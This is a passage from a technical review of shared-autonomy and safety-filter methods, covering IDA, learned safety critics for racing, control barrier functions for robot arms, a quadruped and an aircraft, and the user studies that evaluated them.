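*Shared Autonomy with IDA* (McMahan, Peng and colleagues, 2024) replaces the penalty for intervening with a test of whether the intervention would help. Interventional Diffusion Assistance (IDA) uses Yoneda and colleagues' diffusion model as its copilot. That model originally changed every command, but IDA compares the copilot's action with the pilot's and executes the copilot's only if it is better for every goal the pilot might have.

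To make that comparison, the team first trained an expert program that knew the goal, and kept its estimates of Q. For a situation s, IDA then calculates

A = average over all goals g of sign[Q(s, copilot's action, g) − Q(s, pilot's action, g)]

The sign is +1 if the copilot's action is better for that goal and −1 if it is worse. IDA intervenes only when A is 1.

The version of Lunar Lander used to test IDA has nine possible landing sites. If the pilot steers left and the copilot would steer right, the pilot's action is better for some of the sites on the left, so IDA leaves it unchanged. If the craft is about to tip over, the copilot's action is better for all nine sites, so IDA executes it instead. IDA doesn't need to infer the pilot's goal, and it has no penalty weight to tune.

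However, the sign discards the size of the difference. If the pilot's action is 100 points worse than the copilot's for eight of the sites and 1 point better for the ninth, A is 7/9 and IDA does nothing. But IDA overrides the pilot if the copilot's action is better by a hundredth of a point for all nine. The rule therefore permits needless corrections, since an action can be slightly worse than the copilot's for every goal and still be safe.

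McMahan and colleagues tested IDA against their version of Tan and colleagues' penalty method. With a simulated pilot whose actions were sometimes random, 21% of flights landed on target without help, 58% with the penalty method and 83% with IDA. With a pilot who often repeated old actions, the figures were 61%, 76% and 100%. The penalty method used a simpler copilot, but IDA still did better when it used the same type, with 83% success for the first pilot and 96% for the second.

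In a simulated arm-reaching task, the pilots reached almost no targets with the copilot that changed every command, possibly because it couldn't infer exactly where the targets were. IDA raised the random pilot's rate from 1.6 to 3.3 targets per minute and left an expert's rate unchanged.

Eight people with no experience of Lunar Lander then flew 90 times each per condition, without knowing which condition they were in.

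| Condition | Landed on target | Crashed | Ran out of time | Landed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 14.0% | 85.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Copilot changes every command | 68.2% | 3.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |
| IDA | 91.7% | 8.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Participants also felt their inputs had about as much influence with IDA as when they flew alone, and more than with the copilot that changed every command. This is good evidence that people benefit when a copilot leaves some of their commands unchanged, at least in a simple game.

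However, flights crashed more than twice as often with IDA as with the constantly active copilot. Excluding flights that ran out of time, which couldn't crash, raises the constant copilot's crash rate only to 4.2%. IDA may have withheld some corrections that would have prevented a crash. The difference could also be due to chance, since there were only eight participants and they varied a good deal.

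McMahan and colleagues proved that IDA doesn't make a nearly perfect pilot worse, and that with a very bad pilot it does at least as well as the copilot alone. For most people, who fall between those extremes, the bound on the loss contains the factor (γ/(1 − γ))², where γ is the discount applied to future rewards. At a typical γ of 0.99 this factor is about 9,800, so the guarantee is too loose to be useful unless the copilot hardly ever intervenes.

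The rule also depends on accurate estimates of Q. An expert trained without randomised starting positions estimated Q poorly in unfamiliar situations, and IDA became less effective.

### When the gate is wrong

A gate introduces a new kind of failure. If it stays closed when a command is dangerous, the robot carries out the command even if the copilot has computed the right override. If it opens when the command is safe, it permits a needless correction.

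Dangerous commands are usually rare, so even an accurate gate opens mostly for safe ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 commands are dangerous and the gate judges 95% of each kind correctly. It opens for about 10 dangerous commands and about 50 safe ones. These mistaken openings do little harm if the copilot barely changes safe commands, as a well-trained residual copilot should. They matter more in a system like IDA, which replaces the whole command. A designer can therefore let a residual copilot's gate open readily, but must then rely on the copilot to keep its corrections to safe commands small.

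Learning when to open the gate is also difficult. Singh, Caniot and colleagues (2026), in *When, Where, and What to Correct*, trained a gate for corrections to an autonomous robot arm, using recordings of runs in which a person occasionally stepped in. Trained on the moments when the person was correcting the arm, the gate never opened in 10 later runs without a person. The person's help had already changed what the arm was doing, so those moments looked different from the ones when the arm needed help.

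Training on the five time steps before each correction worked better, and the gate opened at some point in all 10 runs, though not necessarily at the right moment. When the arm had to put a marker into a narrow groove, the gate anticipated only 17 of 36 corrections in recordings held out for testing. The corrected arm still succeeded in 7 of 12 attempts, up from 3. That gain is useful for inserting markers, but a gate that missed half of all dangerous commands would be a poor safeguard.

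A gate can also reduce error in one phase of a task and increase it in another. In *TacPilot*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used one gate for corrections to an arm's movement and another for corrections to its gripper. They replayed 12 expert runs and compared the system's commands with the expert's. During the approach, the movement gate cut the mean squared error by about three-quarters compared with a correction that was always on. During alignment, it raised the error by 17% because it blocked helpful corrections. Overall, the commands were closer to the expert's without the movement gate. The gripper gate, however, reduced the average gripper error by 80%.

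Misjudgements may also become more dangerous in crowded surroundings. Wu, Liu and colleagues, who also tested REASAN, trained a network to predict which speeds are safe in each direction around a four-legged robot. Their robot uses these predictions as advice, but a gate could use them to decide whether a command needs correcting. Among slow obstacles, 8% of the speed range that the network rated as safe was unsafe, and the network missed 10% of the range that was safe. In the densest crowd, these figures were 24% and 14%, so a gate would more often have stayed closed when the robot needed an override. The true figures may be worse, because the team measured them only in runs that reached the goal.

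## Racing cars: overriding a driver without taking over

Unlike a gate, which only permits or blocks a correction, a safety filter for racing cars also uses its prediction of danger to calculate how large the correction should be. The motorsport project *Safety with Agency* designed this filter for human drivers and tested it with 83 people. Chuang and colleagues tried the same filter on a robot hand.

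The team, from Princeton University and the Toyota Research Institute, worked in Assetto Corsa, a realistic racing simulator. In *AI Co-Drivers Shouldn't Drive You Off the Track*, d'Oleire Uquillas calls racing a stress test for shared autonomy because it combines high speeds, split-second decisions and tight safety margins. Racing also suits a cautious copilot poorly, since drivers want to get close to the car's limits.

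### A critic that predicts the worst moment ahead

The filter relies on a safety critic, Q(s, a). Let g(s) be a safety margin, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle or the edge of the track, which turns negative once the car has failed. The critic predicts the smallest margin the car will have from now on if it takes action a in state s and then drives as safely as it can. Higher values are therefore safer, the reverse of FAITH's critic. The value of the state itself is that of its best action:

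V(s) = max over a of Q(s, a)

If s′ is the state that follows, then Q(s, a) is the smaller of g(s) and V(s′). Suppose the car has 5 metres to spare now, but even perfect driving after the next action would bring it within 2 metres of a wall. Then Q is 2. Training usually discounts the future slightly:

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ)g(s) + γ·min(g(s), V(s′))

Here γ is slightly below 1, so the repeated updates converge to a single answer. Like the surgical robot's safety critic, this one bases its value on the worst moment rather than the sum of rewards.

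Training also produces a fallback policy, which outputs the action that the critic rates as safest. The program learns the critic and the policy from the results of its own driving in the simulator, without equations for the tyres or the engine.

It also doesn't need a surrogate operator to define the value, because the critic scores the next action as if the safest possible driving will follow, whoever is at the wheel. The lander and drone copilots of 2020 depended heavily on which pilots they had trained with. A critic avoids that problem, though it still has to be accurate in the situations real drivers get into.

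### Taking over at the last moment

The least-restrictive filter, which the racing team calls a last-resort filter, is the simpler way to use a critic. As on the robot hand, it executes the original command until the critic predicts a failure, then switches to the fallback action.

Suppose a car is heading straight for a wall at 40 metres per second (144 kilometres per hour) and can brake at 10 metres per second squared. It needs 80 metres to stop. If it is d metres from the wall, its best possible final gap is

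V = d − 80

At 100 metres, V is 20. The filter checks the command every tenth of a second, and the car covers 4 metres in that time. V therefore falls by 4 between checks if the driver doesn't brake, but stays the same if the driver brakes fully, because full braking is already included in how V is calculated.

A driver who never touches the brake keeps control until V drops below 4, which happens less than 84 metres from the wall. One more step without braking would then make a collision unavoidable, so the filter raises the brake from zero to its maximum in a single step.

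This filter leaves every safe command unchanged, so it makes no needless corrections by the definition used so far. But its override can be larger than necessary because, like any switch, it replaces the driver's steering along with the braking.

### Finding the closest acceptable action

The human-centred filter solves a small problem at every step:

minimise ‖a − a_h‖ subject to Q(s, a) ≥ βV(s)

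As before, a_h is the driver's command and a is the one the car executes. The number β lies between 0 and 1 and limits how quickly the car can use up its margin. With β = 0.9, each step must preserve at least 90% of the value. Starting from 40, the value can't fall below 36 after one step or 32.4 after two. If the critic is right, the value can approach zero but never go below it.

The condition is a type of control barrier function. The usual kind requires a known model of the robot to predict where a command will lead. Here the critic has already learned how safe the result of each action will be, so the filter can compare actions without a model of the car.

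In the braking example, let f be the fraction of full braking. The value falls by about 4(1 − f) in one step, so with β = 0.9 the filter requires

4(1 − f) ≤ 0.1V, or f ≥ 1 − V/40

Each row below is a separate case in which the car is still travelling at 40 metres per second and the driver isn't braking.

| Distance to wall | Value V | Braking, last-moment filter | Braking, human-centred filter |
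|---|---|---|---|
| 140 m | 60 | 0% | 0% |
| 120 m | 40 | 0% | 0% |
| 110 m | 30 | 0% | 25% |
| 100 m | 20 | 0% | 50% |
| 90 m | 10 | 0% | 75% |
| 82 m | 2 | 100% | 95% |

If the driver still hasn't braked at 120 metres, the human-centred filter applies the brakes gradually, reaching about 62% of full force after one second and about 83% after two. A driver who brakes harder than the filter requires feels no correction.

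At 100 metres, the filter applies 50% braking even though the driver could safely wait a little longer. The gentler response relies on small, unnecessary corrections like this one to avoid a violent, necessary one later. A larger β makes the filter intervene earlier. In the example, braking begins at 120 metres with β = 0.9, at 160 metres with 0.95 and at 480 metres with 0.99.

With β = 0 the filter would wait as long as the last-moment filter, but it would still choose the closest safe action. At 82 metres it would first apply about 50% braking, because losing 2 metres of margin would still leave the car just able to stop. The two filters therefore differ in when they intervene and in what action they take.

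If V is negative, no action meets the condition. With V = −10 and β = 0.9, the filter would need an action with a value of at least −9, but the best available action has a value of −10. The filter can then only execute the safest action, which will keep the car safe only if the critic underestimated V.

### How this differs from a learned correction

Subtracting the driver's command from the executed one gives a correction, a_r = a − a_h, as in residual shared autonomy. But here the filter computes the correction at each step from the driver's command and the critic, rather than using a network trained to output it.

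Schaff and Walter also minimised the correction subject to a safety condition, but during training and on average over many flights. Here the condition applies to each command separately, so even an extreme command can't make a violation worthwhile, as it could with a fixed penalty weight. Changing β also doesn't require retraining.

However, the filter depends entirely on the critic, so it permits a dangerous action if the critic overrates it. To allow for such errors, Chuang and colleagues had the critic in their version predict a range of possible values and used the average of the worst ones. On their robot hand, critic-based filters still did worse than a learned correction, probably because slips are hard to predict.

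Finding the closest action also takes some computation. Chuang and colleagues searched only along the line between the task policy's action and the fallback action, blending the two with the smallest weight on the fallback that meets the condition. The filter recalculates this weight at every step and sets it to zero whenever the original command is acceptable. This search is fast, but it can change the command more than necessary. If the fallback action brakes and steers left, a car that only needs more braking will also get some unwanted steering.

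Even a full search depends on how the designer measures distance between actions. Steering and braking have no common unit, so the designer has to decide how much extra braking counts the same as a small turn of the wheel, and a driver may not agree with that choice.

### Eighty-three drivers, three conditions

Each participant in the racing study drove in person under one of three conditions: no filter, the last-moment filter or the human-centred filter. Everyone completed three sessions, and the filters were active only in the second. Whenever the human-centred filter intervened, a display showed how much it was changing each control.

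A failure meant leaving the track or colliding. These are the results for the human-centred filter in the second session, where "significant" means p < 0.05:

| Measure | Compared with no filter | Compared with the last-moment filter |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per minute | Significantly fewer | Fewer, not significant |
| Drivers' confidence in their safety | Significantly higher | Higher, not significant |
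| Abruptness of control inputs | No significant difference | Significantly lower |
| Jerk (how suddenly acceleration changes) | No significant difference | Significantly lower |
| Rated sense of control | Lower, not significant | Significantly higher |
| Rated smoothness | Lower, not significant | Significantly higher |
| Satisfaction | Significantly higher | Significantly higher |

Participants with the human-centred filter had almost no failures in the second session. The filter also made fewer large changes to their commands than the last-moment filter did.

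The measure of abruptness was the average squared change in the controls from one step to the next, so sudden changes count heavily.

The racing team suggests two reasons for the smoother driving. The condition on the critic tightens gradually, and the filter stays close to the driver's own commands, which are already smooth. The last-moment filter, by contrast, switches between two unrelated sources of commands.

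The study gives good evidence that drivers prefer the human-centred filter to a last-moment takeover. But the human-centred filter both intervenes earlier and stays closer to the driver's commands, and the study can't show which of these differences drivers liked. Testing a third filter with β = 0 would have separated the two.

The evidence that the filter doesn't reduce the driver's sense of control is weaker. Unassisted drivers gave the highest average ratings for control and smoothness, and the team bases its conclusion on the differences not being statistically significant. If the groups were about equal, each had 27 or 28 people. With groups that small, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about three-quarters of a standard deviation or more, so the study could easily have missed a modest drop in the sense of control.

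The team's hypotheses covered safety, control, comfort and satisfaction, but not speed. The filter can start braking before the last safe moment, so a racing driver would also want to know whether it slows their laps.

### Why a filter need not cost performance

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a safety filter doesn't necessarily limit what a robot can achieve, though researchers often assume it does. Oh, Hu and Fisac worked on both that paper and the racing study.

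Their theorem concerns a perfect filter. First take the largest set of states from which the robot can avoid failure for ever. An action is safe if the robot is certain to remain in that set afterwards, whatever chance does. A perfect filter φ then has two properties:

1. φ(s, a) is always a safe action.
2. φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already safe.

The proof treats the filter as part of the robot's surroundings. The robot can choose any action, but the world responds to the filtered one. The best total reward it can then expect from state s satisfies

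V*(s) = max over all a of [r(s, φ(s, a)) + γE V*(s′)]

where r is the reward, γ is the discount, E is the average over chance and s′ is the state that follows the filtered action. (V* measures reward here, unlike the safety value V.) Because of the two properties, the filter's possible outputs are exactly the safe actions. Searching over all actions and filtering them is therefore the same as searching over the safe actions alone:

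V*(s) = max over safe a of [r(s, a) + γE V*(s′)]

With a discount factor below 1, this equation has only one solution, so the best filtered policy achieves exactly the same return as the best policy that never fails. A nearly optimal filtered policy falls short of that return by no more than it did in training.

The theorem rules out any loss from the filter compared with the best safe policy. A filtered robot can still do worse than one that is allowed to hit walls, for example when the fastest route to a goal runs through a wall.

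It also requires training to begin in a state from which the robot can avoid failure. The rewards must be bounded, and neither they nor the robot's dynamics may change over time. The learning algorithm must explore enough and use suitable step sizes to find the best policy, and the robot must use the same filter during and after training.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated two-wheeled car, with five training runs per method. In one task the car had to reach a goal without hitting pillars or a wall, and in the other it had to drive fast around a circle inside a square wall. One filter used only the learned critic. The other simulated up to 100 steps of the fallback policy after each proposed action and accepted the action if the car could stop.

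The simulating filter had no violations in either task. The critic-only filter had some, because its network made errors, but fewer than ordinary reinforcement learning or CPO (also used in the lane-keeping test). Final rewards with either filter matched or exceeded those of the two unfiltered methods. On the circle, the car with the simulating filter learned much faster and earned the highest reward, probably because it spent less time on driving that ended at the wall.

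These results are consistent with the theorem but aren't a very strict test of it, since nobody knows the reward of the best possible safe policy in either task. Matching an unfiltered method is easy if that method trains poorly.

### Replacing the learning algorithm with a driver

When the learner is a person, the first difficulty is that the filter drivers preferred isn't perfect. With β above zero, it changes some commands that are already safe, such as coasting at 100 metres from the wall, so it lacks the second property. A last-moment filter with an exact critic would satisfy both properties, but the racing participants liked it less. Oh and colleagues recommend the most permissive filter available, which is sound advice when the learner is a machine and abrupt takeovers don't matter.

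People do mind them, and the theorem's reward has no place for this. It depends only on the executed action, so a safe command and an unsafe one that the filter turns into the same action earn the same reward. A driver's reward might look more like

r(s, φ(s, a)) − c‖φ(s, a) − a‖

where c is how much the driver dislikes being corrected. With a perfect filter, this extra term doesn't lower the best achievable score. An expert who knows exactly where the limits are can give only safe commands and never feel the filter. But everyone else loses something at each override, and the human-centred filter makes that loss smaller by keeping the overrides small.

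It is also doubtful that a driver would ever reach the theorem's optimum. The simulated cars trained for at least 100,000 steps and explored a wide range of actions, whereas a person practises for an hour or so and may never try a different line through a corner. The guarantee applies only at the end of learning, so it doesn't cover how well the driver performs before then.

A learner that hasn't adapted to its filter can do badly. Earlier reports cited by Oh and colleagues describe "chattering", in which a robot keeps attempting an unsafe action and the filter keeps overriding it. According to *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026), a filter can also create new resting points that the original controller didn't have. For example, a controller that always heads straight for its goal may stop in front of an obstacle, because the filter cancels its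 forward motion and nothing makes it go around. A person would see the problem and adapt by steering to one side.

The requirement of fixed rewards is harder to meet with a person. A driver may want a fast lap one time and to practise a single corner the next. This does little harm to the filter, which does not depend on the driver's goal. Disagreement about what counts as failure is a more serious problem, because the theorem takes that definition as given. Suppose the engine catches fire and the driver wants to pull off onto the grass. The racing study counts leaving the track as a failure, so the filter would act to keep the burning car on the asphalt.

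Other drivers are also a problem, because an action is safe in the theorem only if no possible outcome can lead to an unavoidable failure. If a rival might swerve at any moment, a perfect filter would have to keep the car out of the rival's reach, and overtaking could become impossible. A filter built on the assumption that rivals behave reasonably would be more practical, but it would lose its guarantee.

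### When the filter is switched off

The theorem allows a learner to become completely dependent on its filter. For example, when a driver with a last-moment filter is about to pass the final braking point, braking fully and not braking at all lead to the same result, because the filter brakes fully if the driver doesn't. So the driver gets no feedback that would favour braking.

This does no harm as long as the filter stays on. Without it, a driver who has stopped braking will crash. Similarly, the simulated drone in Yun and colleagues' test flew above the ceiling once its safety layer was gone. *CBF-RL* (2025), which introduced one of the methods in the lane-keeping test, tries to prevent this by also rewarding the robot for safer actions during training. A real humanoid trained this way avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter.

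*AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studied whether people who practice with an assistant learn to fly well alone. In a drone-racing simulator, 33 participants controlled the drone's roll and yaw while a program handled the rest. Each flew two laps alone, then 15 laps with one of three assistants (about 40 minutes), then two more alone.

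One assistant was a minimally invasive copilot modelled on the human-centred racing filter, although it also helped to complete the course. The second reduced its help on a fixed schedule. The third was a coach that adjusted its help to the pilot's estimated skill and to the situation, and sometimes let the pilot fail. The changes below are between the unassisted laps before and after training:

| Assistant | Lap time | Failures per lap |
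|---|---|---|
| Minimally invasive copilot | −6.2% (p = 0.62) | −1.11 (p = 0.38) |
| Fixed fading schedule | −11.3% (p = 0.21) | −2.00 (p = 0.027) |
| Adaptive coach | −27.9% (p = 0.005) | −3.52 (p < 0.001) |

Only the adaptive coach's group improved reliably on both measures. But with 11 people per group, the differences between the coach and the other two assistants weren't statistically significant (p between 0.09 and 0.16). No group practised alone, so the study can't show whether the minimally invasive copilot slowed learning or just didn't speed it up.

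*Proximal State Nudging* (Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) did include a group that practised alone. Thirty people drove two practice laps in a racing simulator, either alone, with an ordinary blend that gave the program 80% of the control, or with assistance that steered them towards situations they could learn from. People with either kind of assistance had fewer than half as many collisions during practice as those driving alone. But the people who practised alone improved their unassisted lap times most, and those who used the ordinary blend improved least. In a parking task with another 30 people, practising alone had no such advantage over the learning-oriented assistance.

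An 80% blend interferes far more than a filter that acts only near danger, so the human-centred filter may not hold back learning as much. One explanation from Srivastava and colleagues could still apply to it, though. Drivers may be unable to tell their own inputs from the program's corrections, and so may credit themselves with getting through a corner when the program's correction saved them. They could miss a gentle correction more easily than an abrupt takeover, which makes the racing filter's display of its interventions important.

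Wang and colleagues argue that a learner wants to do well now, with whatever help is available, while a coach should care how well the learner would do without it. A filter that minimises its corrections serves neither objective directly. This hardly matters for someone who will always drive with the filter, but gradually withdrawing the help may be better for a trainee. In *Cyber Racing Coach* (2025), drivers whose steering assistance faded as they improved ended up faster and more consistent than those who had full assistance throughout or none.

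## Robot arms, a quadruped and an aircraft: a hard constraint on the final command

The racing filter checked the commands of a driver who had no other help. In many shared-control systems, a helper program also issues commands, and the robot executes a mixture of the person's and the program's. Checking only the person's command would miss any danger that the mixing creates. Some designers therefore apply the safety condition to the final, combined command. They calculate the condition from an explicit model of the robot, whereas the racing team used a learned critic.

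### How two safe targets average to an unsafe one

Take the earlier case of a pillar that the person and the program mean to pass on opposite sides. Say the pillar has a radius of 5 centimetres, and the operator of a robot arm wants the gripper to pass 10 centimetres to the left of its centre, while the helper program wants it to pass 10 centimetres to the right. Either path clears the pillar by 5 centimetres. If α is the helper's share of the control, the blended position is

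x = (1 − α)(−10) + α(10) = −10 + 20α

The gripper hits the pillar at any α between 0.25 and 0.75. At 0.2 it gets past, but with only 1 centimetre to spare.

A set of positions is convex if the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. If the safe positions form a convex set, the average of any two is also safe. The space around an obstacle isn't convex, so the average of two safe positions there can be unsafe.

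Many systems lower α when the two targets are far apart, which would help here. But α then rises gradually as the targets come together, and the usual formula for α does not include the obstacle's position.

### A barrier inside the arm's inverse kinematics

*A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues, 2026) keeps the blending and handles collisions in the next step, inverse kinematics, which converts the blended target for the gripper into the joint angles the motors need. Checking for collisions at this step makes sense because the arm's elbow can hit a shelf even when the gripper's target is clear.

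The solver looks for joint angles that bring the gripper close to its target, keep the motion smooth and stop the arm from hitting itself. BarrierIK adds a control barrier function. Let φ be the smallest distance between any part of the arm and an obstacle, which is negative if they overlap, and let ε be a safety margin. Then

h = φ − ε

and each step has to satisfy

(change in h) + γh + ch³ ≥ 0

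where γ and c are positive constants. With γ = 0.1 and no cubic term, this is the racing filter's rule of preserving 90% of the margin at each step, with a measured distance in place of the critic's prediction. The cubic term lets the arm approach faster from far away. If h is already negative, the condition forces the arm to back out.

For comparison, the team built one solver with a penalty that grows as the arm gets closer to an obstacle, and another that ignores obstacles.

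They first ran all three on scripted motions, 40 times each. In one task the gripper passed through four openings in a shelf-like frame, along a path designed to clip the edges. The arm averaged 44.1 collisions per run when the solver ignored obstacles, 19.3 with the penalty and 16.8 with BarrierIK. Among slowly moving obstacles, the averages were 13.4, 1.6 and 2.1, in the same order.

Under BarrierIK's nominally hard constraint, the arm still collided about as often as it did under the penalty. The contacts were shorter and shallower, but the joints moved less smoothly. Their average jerk was 15% higher than with the penalty on the shelf task and 62% higher among the moving obstacles.

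Guler and colleagues attribute the remaining contacts to two approximations. The solver predicts the change in h as if distance varied in proportion to the joint angles, which is accurate only for small steps. It also accepts answers that meet the constraint to within a numerical tolerance. They therefore describe the guarantee as approximate.

### Ten people, six modes

Ten people then used virtual reality to steer a simulated arm among obstacles, pick up three cubes and put them in a basket. Each person tried all three solvers with and without a helper program that pulled the gripper towards a grasp, making five attempts in each of the six modes. An attempt failed after three minutes or more than five collisions.

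| Obstacle handling | Without the helper | With the helper |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 80% success | About 80% success, more collisions than without the helper |
| Penalty | About 80% success | Lower and more variable success, more collisions than without the helper, shorter times when successful |
| BarrierIK | Highest median success, fewest collisions of all | About 80% success, fewest collisions of the three modes with the helper |

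The short times for the assisted penalty mode are misleading, because they leave out its many failed attempts.

The collision counts fit the pillar example. Adding the helper led to more collisions when the solver ignored obstacles or only penalised them. BarrierIK made this increase smaller, but the arm collided least when people used BarrierIK without the helper. The study had ten participants, so these are trends rather than firm results.

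One group of participants preferred having no assistance and no obstacle handling, and the other preferred the helper combined with BarrierIK. Both modes also got good ratings for control and workload, while the helper without a hard constraint got mixed ratings. Guler and colleagues suggest that people value either a predictable robot or help that reliably avoids obstacles. The first group might have chosen differently with a real arm, since collisions in virtual reality cause no damage. No difference in the combined ratings between any two modes was statistically significant.

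### How far a "safe" arm went into the shelf

*A Shared Autonomy Framework for Assisted Teleoperation Using Control Barrier Functions* (Sun, 2025), a master's thesis by one of BarrierIK's developers, later found larger violations. It compared BarrierIK with three controllers that apply barrier conditions to the joints' velocities instead of their positions. On scripted motions, BarrierIK typically let the arm go 4 to 7 centimetres into the obstacles in a narrow passage and 12 to 14 centimetres into a shelf. The other three controllers always kept the arm clear, usually by 2 to 5 centimetres.

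But in most runs, the arm with BarrierIK violated a constraint about 1% of the time or less. That figure alone would give the misleading impression that the arm barely touched anything.

The velocity-based controllers build on a method from *Safe, Task-Consistent Manipulation with Operational Space Control Barrier Functions* (Morton and Pavone, 2025). In one demonstration, a person deliberately steered an arm towards danger, and the arm met all 168 of its safety conditions throughout.

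The thesis doesn't isolate the effect of using velocities, because BarrierIK ran without a helper program and the other three had one. A filter can also obstruct the operator by being slow, even if it changes each command very little. In the thesis's user study, which had only four participants, one of the velocity-based controllers never let the arm collide, but it updated only about 20 times a second, and participants complained that the arm lagged behind their hand. They failed to grasp the object in nearly 40% of their attempts at the shelf with this controller, more than with any other.

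### Making sure a safe command always exists

A barrier condition is of little use if the robot reaches a state where no command can satisfy it. Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal Intervention Shared Control with Guaranteed Safety under Non-Convex Constraints*, designed their controller around this problem. At each step it solves

minimise ‖u − u_h‖² subject to the next state being in S

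where u_h is the operator command and u is the executed one. The set S has a special property. From every state in S, at least one permitted command keeps the robot in S, whatever disturbance occurs, as long as the disturbance stays within a stated bound. A robot that starts in S therefore always has a safe command available. Control engineers call this recursive feasibility.

Checking only for collisions wouldn't be enough. The warehouse drone, flying at 2 metres per second and 0.4 metres from the wall, hasn't hit anything but can no longer stop in time. That state is outside S, so the controller would have acted before the drone reached it.

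Obstacles make S non-convex. To avoid a rectangle, a robot has to be to its left, to its right, above it or below it. The team computed a separate safe set for each side in advance, and at each step the solver picks the combination of sides that requires the smallest change to the command. It would therefore send the robot to the left or right of the pillar, never down the middle.

The team's test maze has five rectangles, and each of their four sides adds a yes-or-no choice. These 20 choices give about a million combinations in the worst case, but the solver took 1.8 milliseconds per step on average.

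### Sixty-six people in a maze

Chaubey and colleagues tested the controller with 66 people, who steered a small simulated robot through the maze to a series of goals. The joystick set the robot's acceleration, so the robot kept drifting after they let go. Everyone did the task with and without the controller, and two groups did this in opposite orders.

| Measure | Result with the controller |
|---|---|
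| Collisions | None |
| Completion time | Shorter (p < 0.001) |
| Mental demand, physical demand, effort and frustration | Lower (p < 0.001) |
| Time pressure | Lower (p < 0.05) |
| "I felt safe avoiding obstacles" (trust) | Higher (p < 0.001) |
| "The agent accurately followed my actions" (control) | Higher (p < 0.001) |

The time saving isn't just a result of avoiding crashes, because the team counted only collision-free stretches of the unassisted runs.

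The rating for control is surprising because people thought the robot followed them more accurately when a program sometimes changed their commands. This is probably because a crash sent the robot back to its last goal, which is much further from what the person wanted than a nudge away from a wall. In the racing study, by contrast, unassisted drivers gave the highest average ratings for control.

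The study measured trust and control with only one question each, and participants' comments show that they knew when they had help. Still, it is one of the larger studies in the field and good evidence that a filter can prevent collisions without making people feel overruled, at least when its model of the robot is exact.

People also drove differently with assistance. One participant wrote, "I tend to choose more aggressive (and shorter) route", which saves time as long as the controller works. Participants who started with the controller took longer when they later drove without it, which Chaubey and colleagues interpret as possible reliance.

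The team also tried the controller on a real arm, which carried a peg 19 millimetres wide through passages 32 millimetres wide, leaving 6.5 millimetres on each side. The controller allowed for a position error of up to 3 millimetres from sensor noise, delay and model errors, which reduced the usable gap to 3.5 millimetres on each side. The peg got through in five trials without a collision. The controller barely changed the user's command when the peg was well aligned and within its speed limit.

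### A quadruped that has to guess the operator's half

Sometimes the planner has to compute its command before the operator's command is available. In *Teleoperator-Aware and CBF-Based Adaptive Nonlinear MPC for Shared Autonomy in Obstacle Avoidance* (Sambhus, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025), a four-legged robot executes a blend of the two commands. The planner has 30% of the control, or 10% whenever the operator touches the joystick. It predicts the operator's commands, chooses its own so that the predicted blend satisfies a barrier condition, and updates its model of the operator while the robot is running.

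Ten people steered the robot around ten cylinders. Each person made two trials by hand, two with shared control and one with ropes that the robot's laser scanner couldn't detect. The robot reached its goal without a collision in all 50 trials.

Shared control cut the operators' effort by 51%, measured as the average squared size of their commands. They used the joystick 42% of the time instead of 88%, and 9 of the 10 said they would prefer shared control for long periods of work.

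Shared control didn't measurably improve safety. The robot's closest approach to a cylinder's centre averaged 44 centimetres with shared control and 45 without it (p = 0.71). Nobody crashed in either case, so there were no crashes for shared control to prevent. It did let people do less while staying about as safe.

The 10% setting also limits what the planner could do in an emergency. Suppose the operator pushes the robot towards a cylinder at its top speed of 0.4 metres per second. To stop it, the planner would have to command

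−(0.9 × 0.4)/0.1 = −3.6 metres per second

If the planner's command has the same speed limit as the robot, it can slow the robot only to 0.32 metres per second. The person keeps control, and the barrier condition can't be met.

The planner therefore uses a soft constraint, which it can violate for a penalty. Sambhus and colleagues compared this with a hard constraint in simulation and found similar clearances. But the solver had to stop after 20 iterations, and the robot then executed its latest answer even if that answer violated the hard constraint. Inside the half-metre safety margin, about 60% of the answers did.

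### When the assistance is the hazard

All of these systems protect the robot from dangerous commands, whether they come from the operator or the automation. *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (Uzun and Yildiz, 2026) addresses automation that goes wrong while a competent pilot is flying. Its example is the Boeing 737 MAX, in which an automatic system repeatedly intervened because of faulty sensor data, with catastrophic results.

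As in residual shared autonomy, the aircraft executes the sum of the pilot's command and the automation's correction. The filter limits only the correction and leaves the pilot's command unchanged.

It is hard to choose what to compare the automation's correction with. Suppose a rule lets the automation move the nose at most 1 degree from the pilot's preferred angle, which the program estimates from the current flight. If faulty automation pushes the nose down by half a degree every second, the estimate shifts as the flight changes. After ten seconds the nose is 5 degrees too low, but the automation has never broken the rule. If the program instead estimates the angle from a simulation of the same flight without assistance, the rule stops the push after two seconds.

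Uzun and Yildiz apply this idea to the pilot's workload, which they define as the squared size of the pilot's command plus the squared rate at which it changes. Their earlier method took its workload limits from the actual flight, and in a test with a drifting fault the limits drifted too. The new method runs a model of the pilot and aircraft without assistance, starting from the same state as the real aircraft when the automation switches on. The workload limits come from this model. A further condition keeps the real aircraft close to it:

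eᵀWe ≤ η²

Here e is the difference between the real state and the model's, W is a matrix that weights the differences that matter for workload, and η sets how much deviation the filter allows. The filter chooses the assistance closest to what the automation proposed that meets these conditions. Such assistance always exists, because switching the automation off meets all of them.

### Four faults in a simulated F-16

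In the test, a pilot had to make the pitch (nose angle) of a simulated F-16 follow a moving target. The pilot was a simple mathematical model, and the working automation was a copy of it. The pilot alone had a root-mean-square error of about 3.5 degrees. The table shows how the error changed from that level and how much of the time the filter altered the assistance.

| Automation | Error without the filter | Error with the filter | Filter active |
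|---|---|---|---|
| Working normally | −30.2% | −12.9% | 57.7% |
| Drifting steadily | +13.8% | +0.9% | 100% |
| Frozen at one value | +7.5% | −0.5% | 100% |
| Reversed | +61.9% | +11.1% | 67.1% |
| Amplified 35 times | +76.7% | −13.3% | 97.2% |

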